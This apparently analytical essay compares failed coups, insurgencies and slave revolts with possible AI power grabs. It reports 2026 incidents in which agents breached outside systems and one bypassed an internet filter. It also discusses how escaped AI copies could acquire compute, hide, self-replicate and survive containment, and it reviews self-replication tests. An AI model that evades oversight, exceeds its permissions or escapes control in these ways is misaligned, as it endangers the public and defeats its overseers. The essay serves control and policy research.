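Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue in *The Rush To Personalize* that a failed coup gives a dictator both a reason and an opportunity to take power from his own allies. Normally his allies can threaten a coup if he takes too much. Once some of them have tried and failed, the threat is less convincing, and the ruler is alert to another attempt. Allies who stayed out have also learned that a rival faction might replace them all, so they may accept a stronger ruler as the safer choice.

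Muammar Gaddafi's Libya is their leading example. After the coup of 1969 he governed with a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he had given up his administrative duties and seemed to be losing power. In 1975 some council members organised a coup that failed. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He later appointed members of his tribe and family to important security posts.

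To test the argument more widely, Timoneda and colleagues used data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, with 139 failed coups in the final sample. They measured personal rule from 0 to 1 using eight indicators. Four cover the ruling party and high office. The other four cover the security forces, including whether the ruler promotes officers for loyalty or has a guard that answers only to him.

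The score rose by an average of 0.06 in years when a dictator survived a coup attempt and by 0.009 in other years. The model's predicted score rises from 0.366 to 0.497 in the two years after a failed coup, an increase of about 36%. Most of the change was in personal control of the security forces. The estimated effect on personal control of the party was smaller and could have been due to chance.

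These comparisons could mislead if coups tend to fail against rulers who were already gaining power, so Timoneda and colleagues built a comparison group for 23 rulers who had survived a coup. They drew it from 39 periods of rule that had seen a successful coup but no failed one, and weighted these so that personal rule had followed a similar path in both groups beforehand. They reason that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds, so the two groups faced similar dangers. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' score was 0.06 higher than the comparison group's. This is better evidence than the simple averages, but the match is imperfect because rulers who lost power may have been worse at concentrating it.

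They also ran two placebo tests, which check whether an effect appears where the theory says it should not. If any violent shock gave dictators an excuse to take more power, personal rule should also have jumped after failed assassination attempts and at the start of civil wars. Neither had a strong positive effect in the short term. This supports the idea that challenges from inside the government have a different effect because they expose disloyal insiders, whereas an attack by a lone gunman reveals little about the ruler's generals.

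The effect is less certain over longer periods. With controls for other causes, the long-run estimates are about 0.04 to 0.06, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Whether the failure starts the change

Some failed coups respond to a power grab that has already begun. In Algeria, President Houari Boumédiène had stopped convening the ruling council, where his rivals had the majority, and had reassigned or dismissed five of its members. Days later, in December 1967, the army's commander, Tahar Zbiri, sent tanks towards the capital. After the coup failed, Boumédiène dissolved the general staff and took personal command of the armed forces. His score rose from 0.427 to 0.59. The failed coup removed the main obstacle to his personal control, but he had been moving towards it for months.

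Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) argue in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* that a failed coup usually strengthens whatever course the ruler had already chosen, because the plotters were often trying to block that course. Rulers who were liberalising continue to liberalise, and those who were becoming more autocratic go further.

Later work revised Thyne and Powell's claim that a failed coup roughly doubles the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy within three years. The claim rested on 13 transitions. Six of them also followed a recent successful coup, and in five more the ruler had lost power in some other way, such as through mass protests or assassination. That left only Zambia and Madagascar, and Madagascar's transition had apparently begun before the failed coup.

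Rulers also respond by adding rival forces, a practice called counterbalancing. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) compared changes over time in autocracies with and without failed coups and found that counterbalancing increased moderately after a failed coup. In Sierra Leone, one of Kyzym's examples, Stevens brought in troops from neighbouring Guinea and proposed a new paramilitary force within two weeks of surviving a coup attempt in March 1971. He paid his remaining soldiers to accept the foreign troops and their own disarmament.

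This makes De Bruin's finding about new forces harder to interpret. If a failed coup leads a ruler to create a militia, and the country then has another coup attempt, the militia may have provoked the second attempt, or both attempts may have had the same cause.

### Why coups recur

Past coups are among the best predictors of future ones, even if a failed coup makes a ruler stronger. In Powell's data, a country has a 38% chance of another attempt in the year after a coup attempt, 17% after five years without one and about 5% after ten. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* finds a smaller difference, with a coup in the past five years adding about ten percentage points to the predicted risk.

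A coup could make the next one more likely by showing officers that it can be done, or by frightening those who expect a purge. But coups would also cluster if countries differed in risk and no coup affected any other. Suppose that half of all countries have a 30% chance of an attempt every year and the other half have a 1% chance. A country that has just had an attempt is almost certainly in the high-risk half, so its chance of another next year is about 29%, compared with an average of 15.5% across all countries, even though the first attempt changed nothing.

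Conditions that persist after a coup attempt probably explain some of the pattern. *The Coup Trap* notes that economic development and competitive elections affect the risk of coups, and that countries where such conditions do not change stay at higher risk. In LSE's model, the strongest predictor is the military's influence over the government, which a single failed coup may not remove.

A ruler can also grow stronger despite repeated coup attempts. Gaddafi's precautions did not prevent further attempts in 1980 and 1993, but both failed. He tightened his control after each and stayed in power until a civil war in 2011.

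### Checks on AI systems, and the incidents of 2026

AI developers can also use a form of counterbalancing, in which one AI system monitors another while outside evaluators and governments watch the developer. De Bruin's findings suggest that it matters what the monitor would lose if the other system took control. A copy of the same model might lose nothing, because both copies could have the same aims. A human regulator would lose a great deal, like a guard that expects the plotters to disband it. A model with different aims might also lose a great deal. But a monitor with enough access to stop the other system could itself become a danger, as a palace guard can.

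A failed attempt by an AI system would expose its possible allies more fully than a failed coup does. Boumédiène had to guess which other officers sympathised with Zbiri, but a developer that caught one copy of a model would have reason to suspect every copy and could withdraw them all. But the developer would have less reason to act than Stevens did. He could have been killed if he had done nothing, while much of the danger from an AI system falls on people outside the company.

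Incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence of how companies react. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These were serious failures of control, though not clearly bids for power.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

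On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and also paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

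Governments took fewer binding steps. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing. New York's RAISE Act will bind developers from January 2027, but the state had finalised it by April, before the incidents. The European Union's main change that July, which was already under way, was to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

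The pauses are evidence that developers can learn from failure. They were presumably expensive, and OpenAI responded more strongly when the problem returned. But OpenAI had said in early August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, so it might have paused some of this work even without the Hugging Face attack. It also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume the work.

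The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The safeguards OpenAI had added by then did not stop the agent involved, though they may have stopped others. A voluntary pause also does not restrict a competitor that has not had such an incident or has not noticed one.

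## How often armed insurgencies win, and how they survive

A developer that catches a misaligned model can withdraw every copy it controls, but not copies that have escaped onto other people's computers. Like guerrillas, escaped copies would be outside the institution they were fighting, hard to find, and probably unable to beat it in open battle. Insurgents have won outright in roughly a third of the wars that ended, though the figure varies a lot with the counting rules. Many more have survived for years, and a few of those have won suddenly after a long stalemate.

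### One set of wars, four success rates

*How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki for the American research organisation RAND, covers 89 insurgencies, the earliest of which began in China in 1934. The intelligence arm of the US Marine Corps commissioned it. By 2006, governments had won 28 of the wars and insurgents 26. Another 19 had mixed outcomes, in which neither side got everything it wanted, and 16 were still going on.

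The analysts counted an insurgent victory if the insurgents overthrew the government, broke away with part of its territory or forced a dramatic political change. They called the outcome mixed if the government survived and only made some concessions. These counts yield several quite different success rates.

| Wars included | What counts as success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | Insurgent victory | 26 / 89 | 29% |
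| Finished wars | Insurgent victory | 26 / 73 | 36% |
| Finished wars with a clear winner | Insurgent victory | 26 / 54 | 48% |
| Finished wars | Insurgent victory or mixed outcome | 45 / 73 | 62% |

The 48% figure leaves out the quarter of finished wars that ended in compromise. Its resemblance to the success rate of coups is therefore misleading, since coups rarely end in compromise. The 29% figure counts unfinished wars as insurgent failures. Two of those wars have since ended decisively, with the government winning in Sri Lanka in 2009 and the Taliban winning in Afghanistan in 2021.

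*Paths to victory*, a later RAND study by Paul and his colleagues, deals with unfinished wars by leaving them out. It covers the 71 most recent insurgencies to have ended by 2010. Paul and his colleagues set aside the wars over colonial rule and apartheid because they thought broader historical forces had decided those wars, not how well the government fought. Governments lost slightly more than half of the remaining 59 wars. The study had no separate category for compromises, so it counted a settlement as a win for whichever side came out of it better.

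An earlier RAND study covered the 30 insurgencies that both began and ended between 1978 and 2008. Governments won just eight of them, perhaps partly because a 30-year window leaves out the longest wars, which governments are slightly more likely to win.

### Whether insurgents have become harder to beat

The political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson compared 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009). Governments won about four in five of the wars before the First World War, but only about two in five of those after it. They attribute the decline to mechanisation. A nineteenth-century army lived off the land and had to deal with villagers every day, so it learned who the rebels were. A modern army travels in vehicles and brings its own supplies, so it has less contact with villagers and learns much less about the rebels.

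The fall in governments' success rate is better established than its cause, and other changes over the same period could explain it. Empires became less legitimate, and during the Cold War rebels could often find a superpower to arm them. Lyall and Wilson found that foreign support for the rebels and foreign occupation were both associated with government defeat. Other scholars have disputed that mechanisation matters once these factors are taken into account.

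In RAND's 89 cases, insurgents who fought for independence or majority rule almost always won once they had become a serious force, with the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya as the main exception. Those who fought to break away from an existing state failed more often than they succeeded. The colonial wars should be applied to AI with particular caution, because a colonial power could withdraw. If AI systems were trying to disempower humanity, people would have nowhere to withdraw to, so they would presumably resist for longer than Portugal did in Angola.

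Researchers at Uppsala University use a much lower threshold, counting any conflict that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. They record whether each period of fighting ends in victory, a peace agreement, a ceasefire or a fall below 25 deaths. In *How and when armed conflicts end* (2010), Joakim Kreutz used these data for 1946 to 2005 and found that conflicts more often ended under unclear circumstances, with the fighting dying down, than in a victory or a peace agreement. A dataset that includes small conflicts will therefore show fewer victories for either side.

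### Groups that died before anyone counted them

RAND's list generally includes only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people, with an average of at least 100 deaths a year and at least 100 on each side. A group that the police broke up after its first bombing would not qualify. Connable and Libicki recognise that these thresholds may bias their results. By one estimate, every Latin American uprising that copied Fidel Castro's in Cuba failed, most so completely that hardly anyone remembers their names. The political scientist Janet Lewis traced rebel groups that formed in Uganda after 1986 and found that most collapsed while still small, often without appearing in the standard datasets.

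If governments had destroyed two other groups for each of the 73 finished wars, before those groups had killed enough people to be counted, including them would lower the insurgents' success rate from 36% to 12%. With ten such groups for each war, the rate would be about 3%.

As with coups, which rate to use for AI depends on the starting point. The rates in the table more closely fit escaped copies that had already done enormous damage. A single copy that had just reached an outside server would be more like the groups Lewis studied, most of which failed.

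### Surviving without winning

The median insurgency lasts ten years. RAND found that governments become slightly more likely to win as a war goes on, although the relationship is weak. This contradicts the common claim that guerrillas win if they do not lose, because the government will eventually tire of fighting. Survival gives insurgents a chance to benefit from the government's later troubles, but it doesn't by itself bring them closer to power.

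Insurgents survive mainly because the government can't find them. Suppose 20 rebels live in a town of 1,000 people, and the army correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of everyone else for rebels. It will arrest 18 rebels and 49 bystanders, so nearly three-quarters of its prisoners will be innocent. If more than 18 of those 49 wrongful arrests each lead an angry brother or friend to join the rebels, the rebels will gain more people than they lost. Townspeople who can be arrested whatever they do gain little by staying loyal, like the officers who face a random purge.

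Usually only local people can solve this problem, so RAND treats their willingness to report rebels as a sign of which side is gaining. Rebels are protected when locals don't report them, but they can lose that protection by attacking civilians. In Peru, the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path killed peasants who resisted them, and the survivors formed armed patrols with help from the army. By 1990 the patrols had tied the guerrillas down in large parts of the countryside. More generally, insurgents win more often when their attacks spare civilians than when they wage broad terror campaigns.

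Difficult terrain seems to help rebels survive more than it helps them win. Insurgencies rarely succeed in urban, middle-income countries, but the RAND team found that it made little difference to who won whether the fighting took place in mountains, jungle or plains.

Foreign help matters much more. Leaving aside mixed and unfinished wars, insurgents who had a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost. When the sponsor withdrew completely, as in Greece in the 1940s, insurgents lost four times as often as they won. Some of this difference may be because states prefer to back likely winners and abandon likely losers, but a group that depends on a neighbour for weapons would clearly struggle without them.

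Insurgents with sanctuary, a place where they could rest and train in safety, won 23 of 52 wars, while those without it won 3 of 22. But insurgents whose sanctuary was in a country simply too weak to expel them won no more often than average. This suggests that a willing host's money, weapons and diplomatic support may help rebels more than safety itself does.

### Recruitment and losses

A simple model shows how small differences can decide whether a rebel group survives. Let N be the number of rebels, r the share of that number who join each month, and l the share whom the group loses to death, capture or desertion. Then

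N next month = N × (1 + r − l).

If a group recruits 10% a month and loses 15%, it shrinks by 5% a month and halves in about 14 months. If it still recruits 10% but loses only 5%, it doubles in about the same time. After five years, a group of 1,000 would have about 46 members in the first case and about 18,700 in the second. The two cases might look the same to an outsider for the first few months.

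The model also helps explain why governments often win slowly. At a net loss of 5% a month, 1,000 rebels fall to 500 within 14 months but take more than 11 years to fall to one. RAND found that violence typically declines gradually when governments win, and that an insurgency can be effectively over for years before either side realises it. A few survivors can wait for a better opportunity, as some members of Shining Path did before the group re-emerged in Peru about a decade after its defeat.

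In reality neither rate stays constant. Recruitment slows once the most willing people have joined, and a large group is harder to hide and feed. A group that is visibly losing attracts fewer recruits, which makes it lose faster, while one that seems about to win may attract people who had stayed neutral. So if rebel numbers have barely changed for ten years, the war may be stable, or a single shock could make them rise or fall quickly.

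### Kabul, Damascus and the Tamil Tigers

The Taliban lost control of Afghanistan in 2001 and fought for almost 20 years without holding a provincial capital for long. In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its troops, and in April 2021 President Biden set a final date. The Taliban overran much of the countryside that spring and summer. They captured their first provincial capital of the offensive on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August, as President Ashraf Ghani fled.

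The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its payroll, although some did not exist, and this was several times the number of Taliban fighters. But its army relied on American air strikes and on foreign contractors to maintain its aircraft, and it was losing both. Many garrisons negotiated their surrender with little fighting. A soldier who expected the next post to surrender had little reason to die defending his own. Undecided officers in a coup face the same problem of having to guess what others will do.

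Syria's government collapsed even faster. The civil war began in 2011, and by 2020 President Bashar al-Assad had regained most of the country with Russian and Iranian help. The front lines then hardly moved for more than four years. On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that governed part of the north-west, attacked with its allies. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that had fought for Assad, had just suffered heavy losses against Israel. Many of Assad's poorly paid soldiers abandoned their posts.

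In both countries, the rebels' opponents lost the outside help they had depended on, and then enough soldiers gave up that others followed and their side collapsed. The rebels had not suddenly become many times larger, but they had survived long enough to take advantage. This is probably the strongest historical reason to worry about a power grab that people have limited but not ended, because containment can fail when the defenders weaken, even if the attackers have not grown.

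A government can also end a long stalemate, as Sri Lanka's did. The Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state for the country's Tamil minority, began a sustained campaign in about 1983. Peace talks failed in the 1980s and again in the 1990s. By 2002 the Tigers ran much of the north and east like a government, and they eventually had a navy and a few light aircraft. But in 2004 their eastern commander broke away with thousands of fighters, and from about 2006 the army attacked with more troops and better equipment. It destroyed the Tigers' forces and killed their leader in May 2009. A UN panel later said it could not rule out as many as 40,000 civilian deaths in the final phase.

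By then the Tigers had lost much of their ability to hide, because they were defending territory with something close to a regular army. The war has not resumed. These three cases show that a frozen conflict can end quickly, but they don't show how often that happens, because many other stalemates continued.

### What dispersed AI copies would need

Escaped AI copies would need chips and electricity rather than food. The most capable models generally run on expensive servers with specialised chips, which are concentrated in data centres that use a lot of power. These models may therefore have few places to hide, and those places may be easy to watch. Smaller models would have many more hiding places because they can run on ordinary computers, but they would usually be less capable.

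The copies might rent computers with money they earned through online work or stole. They could increase their numbers by copying themselves, without having to persuade recruits. For sanctuary, they could use machines whose owners had not noticed them, or find a state or criminal group willing to shelter them. Guerrillas gain little from a host that tolerates them only because it is weak, but hidden copies might gain more, since computing power is most of what they need. A willing government could offer much more, including protection from foreign police and a steady supply of chips.

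*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as five "survival dependencies". It argues that an AI system would need all five to operate globally, although fewer might be enough in one region. A copy that only had to survive this year could rely on human technicians to replace broken parts, as long as they didn't know they were working for it. To survive a conflict in which people stopped making chips, it would need its own factories and robots.

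Copying could make the growth model run much faster. If the copies grew by 10% and lost 5% each day rather than each month, they would double every two weeks, and a single survivor could become 1,000 copies in about 142 days. A lone guerrilla, by contrast, would have to persuade strangers to join him. Removing 99.9% of 10,000 copies might therefore have a much less lasting effect than removing 99.9% of 10,000 rebels, since the ten surviving copies could rebuild the rest.

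But because the copies are identical, a method that detects one may detect all of them. Losses could then jump from 5% a day to nearly 100% within hours, at least on machines that defenders could inspect. The number of available chips would also limit growth, especially if the copies had to pay for them. These daily rates are illustrative, and nobody knows what the real ones would be.

### Tests of self-replication

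The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, examined whether models could do what they would need to do to survive independently. Its *RepliBench* (2025) has 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running.

The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself in the real world. The models could do many of the individual steps, such as renting cloud computers and copying weights past simple security. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in nine when the researchers used only the hardest version of each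 task.

That score measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would still score about 52%. Allowing ten attempts may be fair for a system that can fail unnoticed, but it is far too generous if the first failure alerts the defenders. Testing the tasks separately also does not show whether a model could complete them all in sequence. A model with an independent 90% chance of success at each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

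AISI later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though it still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Models have improved considerably since, especially at long computer tasks, so these results are poor evidence that the best systems of late 2026 would fail. The tests also do not show whether a model would try to escape without being asked.

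### Stopping copies that have already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers what the United States could do if a hostile AI were already spreading worldwide and threatening people on a catastrophic scale. It covers only three measures that could reach the whole world and that one country might take alone at short notice. Vermeer found none of them reliable.

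The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Even then, ordinary building materials might protect many of the computers, while the damage to power grids could cripple the human response. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for an attack on them.

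Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate. But the network has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work, and hospitals, banks and food suppliers also depend on it. The third measure, releasing other AI programs to hunt the copies, could be more precise, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of those programs as well.

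The first two measures harm everyone who uses the same infrastructure as the AI system, much as an army that cannot tell rebels from townspeople harms both. If the system has shielded machines or backups, the measures may harm people more than they harm the system. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan and coordinate in advance and, above all, prevent such a situation.

His conclusion applies to an extreme case. He assumes that the AI system could function without human maintenance, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of dispersed copies. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks they would probably be an important part of any response. His study therefore gives little reason to doubt that people could stop a smaller outbreak that depended on a few large data centres.

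Researchers have begun to rehearse decisions of this kind on behalf of governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Gruetzemacher divides the response into two stages. Containment stops the AI system from operating freely by cutting off the infrastructure it depends on, and "threat neutralization" removes what is left before people restore that infrastructure. Without the second stage, dormant copies could start running again as soon as the power came back. Defeated insurgents have similarly gone quiet and returned, but dormant copies would not age, run out of food or decide to go home.

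He recommends different measures for different causes. If many AI systems have got out of control by interacting too quickly, and none is trying to take power, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange may be enough. An AI system that is deliberately resisting would adapt to each measure, so governments would need to plan a series of increasingly strong ones. They would first monitor systems more closely and isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and computing facilities. The last resort would be to shut down power and industrial production, which could itself kill a very large number of people.

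Gruetzemacher therefore puts much of his hope in resilience. One part is protecting the systems an AI would need to survive without people, for example by keeping a physical shutdown for power plants in human hands. The other is making drastic containment less harmful, with backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly for treating resilience as a core part of national AI strategy.

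Resilience could also affect whether an AI system attempts a takeover. If a government could shut down a region's data centres for a month without anyone going hungry, its threat to do so would be more believable, and a system that weighed its chances might decide not to try. But nobody has tested this kind of deterrence.

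## Slave revolts and slave soldiers

Most AI systems work under supervision for companies that limit their tools, their permissions and their contact with one another. Slaveholders also depended on the labour of people who often outnumbered them, and they watched those people, kept weapons from them and tried to stop them communicating. The comparison concerns only this structure of control. Enslaved people had every right to free themselves, and the comparison does not imply that AI systems share their moral position or that their revolts were morally similar to an AI power grab.

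Enslaved labourers revolted often, but they overthrew slavery across a whole country only once, in what became Haiti. In Egypt, by contrast, a corps of about a thousand slave soldiers killed their sultan in 1250, and soldiers recruited in the same way ruled the country until 1517.

### Revolts at sea

The best figures come from Atlantic slave ships, because ports recorded many voyages whether or not there was a revolt. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) uses records from Nantes in France, where about 8.6% of returning slave ships had experienced a revolt or an attack. It estimates the share for all slaving voyages at 8% to 10%.

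Lists of known revolts give a much lower rate. Richardson counted 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, in data on more than 27,000 voyages. That is about 1.5% of voyages, and most of the gap is probably due to revolts that left no record. For example, Eltis notes in *Abolition and Identity in the very Long Run* that the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reported none of the five revolts that other sources show on English ships between 1702 and 1704, but reported revolts often by the 1740s. His longer list has 579 revolts and attacks, almost four-fifths of them between 1726 and 1800. He thinks revolts became both more common and more likely to reach print in those years.

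Few shipboard revolts succeeded. In USA Today Network's *Shipboard revolt*, Eltis said captives seized about 40 ships and returned to Africa in them, which is about 10% of Richardson's 392 recorded revolts. But if one in ten of the 27,000 voyages had a revolt, there were about 2,700 revolts and the success rate was about 1.5%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because failed revolts, like failed coups, are easier to miss than successful ones. Even among the ships that returned, Behrendt and his colleagues found that African slave traders seized many and sold the captives again.

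One successful revolt took place in 1730 on the *Little George*, a small Rhode Island ship. Its 96 captives broke out of their irons before dawn, killed three of the crew and trapped the captain in his cabin. They were only six days from the coast, so they sailed back, ran the ship aground in the Sierra Leone River and waded ashore.

Nobody knows how many people died in these revolts. Rhode Island captains and newspapers reported 17 in which more than 100 captives and over a dozen sailors died in total, but captains had reasons to hide their losses. A few disasters may account for much of the overall death toll. When the *New Britannia* exploded during a revolt in 1773, only two of the 289 people on board survived.

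### What made a ship revolt more likely

Slave ships with fewer captives, and fewer men among them, were more likely to have a revolt. *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) explains this as a collective action problem. Everyone on board would benefit if the captives defeated the crew, but those who fought risked torture and death, so each captive had a reason to leave the fighting to others. This is harder to do in a small group, where people can see who is holding back. The study covered 5,946 voyages between 1750 and 1775, according to PsyPost's *Collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts on America-bound slave ships*.

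Behrendt and his colleagues offer a different explanation. European crews thought women were weak and docile, so they guarded them less closely and often kept them near the ship's weapons, which the women could then pass to the men. In *If We Must Die*, a study of nearly 500 shipboard rebellions, Taylor also found that women and children sometimes played a decisive part because they could move more freely.

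Revolts may also partly explain the small numbers. Almost two-thirds took place in African waters, and a ship whose captives rebelled while it was still loading might have sailed with fewer people. In 1795, for example, the captain of the *Liberty* let his first six captives walk about the deck, and they killed him and a mate with an axe.

Revolt rates varied greatly by where captives came from. Captives from Upper Guinea, the coast from Senegal to roughly Ivory Coast, made up about 10% of the total but accounted for 40% of revolts. Those from Angola and the Congo basin made up nearly half of all captives but accounted for only 10% of revolts. Upper Guinea therefore had roughly 20 times as many revolts per captive. Eltis suggests that many captives were prisoners of war and used to fighting, but this does not explain why the regions differed so much.

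A shared language also helped captives revolt. In 1722 Captain Messervy of the *Ferrers* bought 300 or more people after a war between two neighbouring peoples. *A Master's Care and Dilligence Should Never be Over* (Buckwalter, 2009) describes how another captain, William Snelgrave, saw danger in holding so many people from one town who spoke one language. Messervy went among them without protection, and they beat him to death. Nearly 80 of the captives died in the fight that followed. Other captains bought people from different regions so that the captives would find it harder to plan together.

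Traders also roughly doubled their crews and built a wooden barricade across the deck so that the sailors could defend themselves from behind it. These precautions were expensive and took up space. Although the rebels nearly always lost, Richardson estimates that the threat of revolt kept about a million other Africans from being shipped to America.

### Informers

On land, plotters had more time to organise and more people who might give them away. Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith, planned to march on Richmond, Virginia, on the night of 30 August 1800. A storm made the march impossible, and he hesitated. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Ten Great Slave Revolts in Colonial America and the United States*, the delay gave two enslaved men in the plot time to reconsider, and they told their owner. Virginia hanged Gabriel and about 25 others, bought the two informers' freedom, set up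 a public guard and passed harsher slave laws.

Freedom was a very effective bribe because it was what the rebels were fighting for. Suppose an enslaved man values freedom at 1 and execution at −5, and he thinks a revolt has a 20% chance of success. If he joins, his expected result is

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.8.

If he stays quiet, his expected payoff is 0.2, since a successful revolt would free him anyway. If he informs, it is 1. Even if the revolt were 99% certain to succeed, informing would still be slightly better than joining or staying quiet. Only loyalty to the other plotters or fear of their retaliation counts against informing. Once he suspects that someone else will talk, he has a reason to talk first, because the authorities may free the first informer and hang the rest.

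Freeing slaves who inform on a planned revolt makes every recruit riskier for the plotters. The owners give up very little, because they can free one or two people and keep thousands enslaved.

Informers' testimony is less reliable as evidence of what the plotters were planning. In 1822 an enslaved man in Charleston told his owner about a planned rising, and the authorities hanged 35 people, including Denmark Vesey, a free carpenter. The informer received his freedom and a yearly pension. The historian Michael Johnson has argued that the court largely created the plot out of testimony it obtained by threats and beatings, but other historians disagree. When informers are rewarded and judges are frightened, courts can find plots that never existed, for the same reasons that governments invent coups.

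### When the revolt became a war

Informers had no warning of a sudden revolt. In *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), the historian Eugene Genovese writes that many slave revolts began more or less spontaneously, because slaves were desperate over hunger, harsh treatment or the loss of a privilege. But these rebels then had to fight a state, usually with few weapons and no allies.

Spartacus began with better fighters than most leaders of slave revolts. In 73 BC about 70 gladiators, whose owners had trained them to use weapons, broke out of a school at Capua, and tens of thousands of people joined them. They defeated several Roman forces while many of Rome's best troops were away in Spain and the east. But Rome could keep raising legions, and no serious faction there wanted the slaves to win. Crassus destroyed the rebel army in 71 BC, and the Romans crucified about 6,000 prisoners.

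The Zanj revolt in southern Iraq lasted 14 years. In 869 a free man, Ali ibn Muhammad, recruited enslaved East Africans who were clearing salt from farmland. The revolt was well timed, because the Turkish slave soldiers of the Abbasid caliphs had spent much of the 860s killing and replacing their rulers. The rebels sacked Basra and built a capital among the canals. Once the caliph's brother al-Muwaffaq had restored order at court, he besieged the rebel capital and offered pardons and rewards to rebels who changed sides. Many accepted, and the city fell in 883.

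Even a revolt with wide support could be short. Amador's revolt on the island of São Tomé in 1595 lasted three weeks, although more than half of an enslaved population of perhaps 10,000 to 12,000 joined him, according to Literary Hub's *How Indigenous West African Communities Resisted the European Slave Trade*.

In Jamaica in 1831, enslaved people outnumbered whites by about ten to one. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned a strike for after Christmas, but it became an armed revolt of up to 60,000 people. Historians disagree about whether living conditions had been getting better or worse. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* notes that the growing strength of the British anti-slavery movement had made emancipation seem imminent. The rebels had few guns, and the colony could call on regular soldiers, militia and the navy. One warship,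 the *Sparrowhawk*, anchored in Montego Bay for over two weeks and landed some of her crew to guard a property, according to *Statistical Reports of the Health of the Navy*. The authorities soon regained control. They killed or executed about 500 enslaved people, and 14 whites died.

Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, and the revolt probably helped persuade it. Eltis makes a similar argument about the ship revolts, which kept slavery in British newspapers for decades. A failed revolt could therefore still change the law if the public came to see that the rebels had a just cause. I doubt a failed AI power grab would win much such sympathy, though it might if many people already thought AI systems could be wronged.

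### Saint-Domingue

In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue had perhaps 500,000 enslaved people and 30,000 to 40,000 whites. The imbalance was somewhat greater than in Jamaica, but that difference seems unlikely to explain why the revolt in Saint-Domingue succeeded and the one in Jamaica collapsed in weeks.

The masters were already divided when slaves on the northern plantations revolted that August. The French Revolution had set royal officials against white colonists who wanted to govern themselves, and many whites in both camps opposed equal rights for free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves. These groups were arming against one another.

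War between empires then gave the rebels weapons and official rank. Spain held the other part of the island, and in 1793 it took rebel leaders into its service, including Toussaint Louverture, a former slave. Britain invaded the same year. The French commissioners were short of troops, so they offered freedom to rebels who would fight for France, and soon declared slavery abolished. The government in Paris confirmed this in February 1794, and Toussaint brought his army over to the French side that spring.

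Many of the rebels already knew how to fight. The historian John Thornton has argued that a good number had been soldiers in the civil wars of Kongo before traders bought them. Toussaint turned such men into a disciplined army. Yellow fever also helped the rebels, because it was far deadlier to newly arrived Europeans. Britain lost more than 12,000 soldiers, mostly to illness, before it withdrew in 1798.

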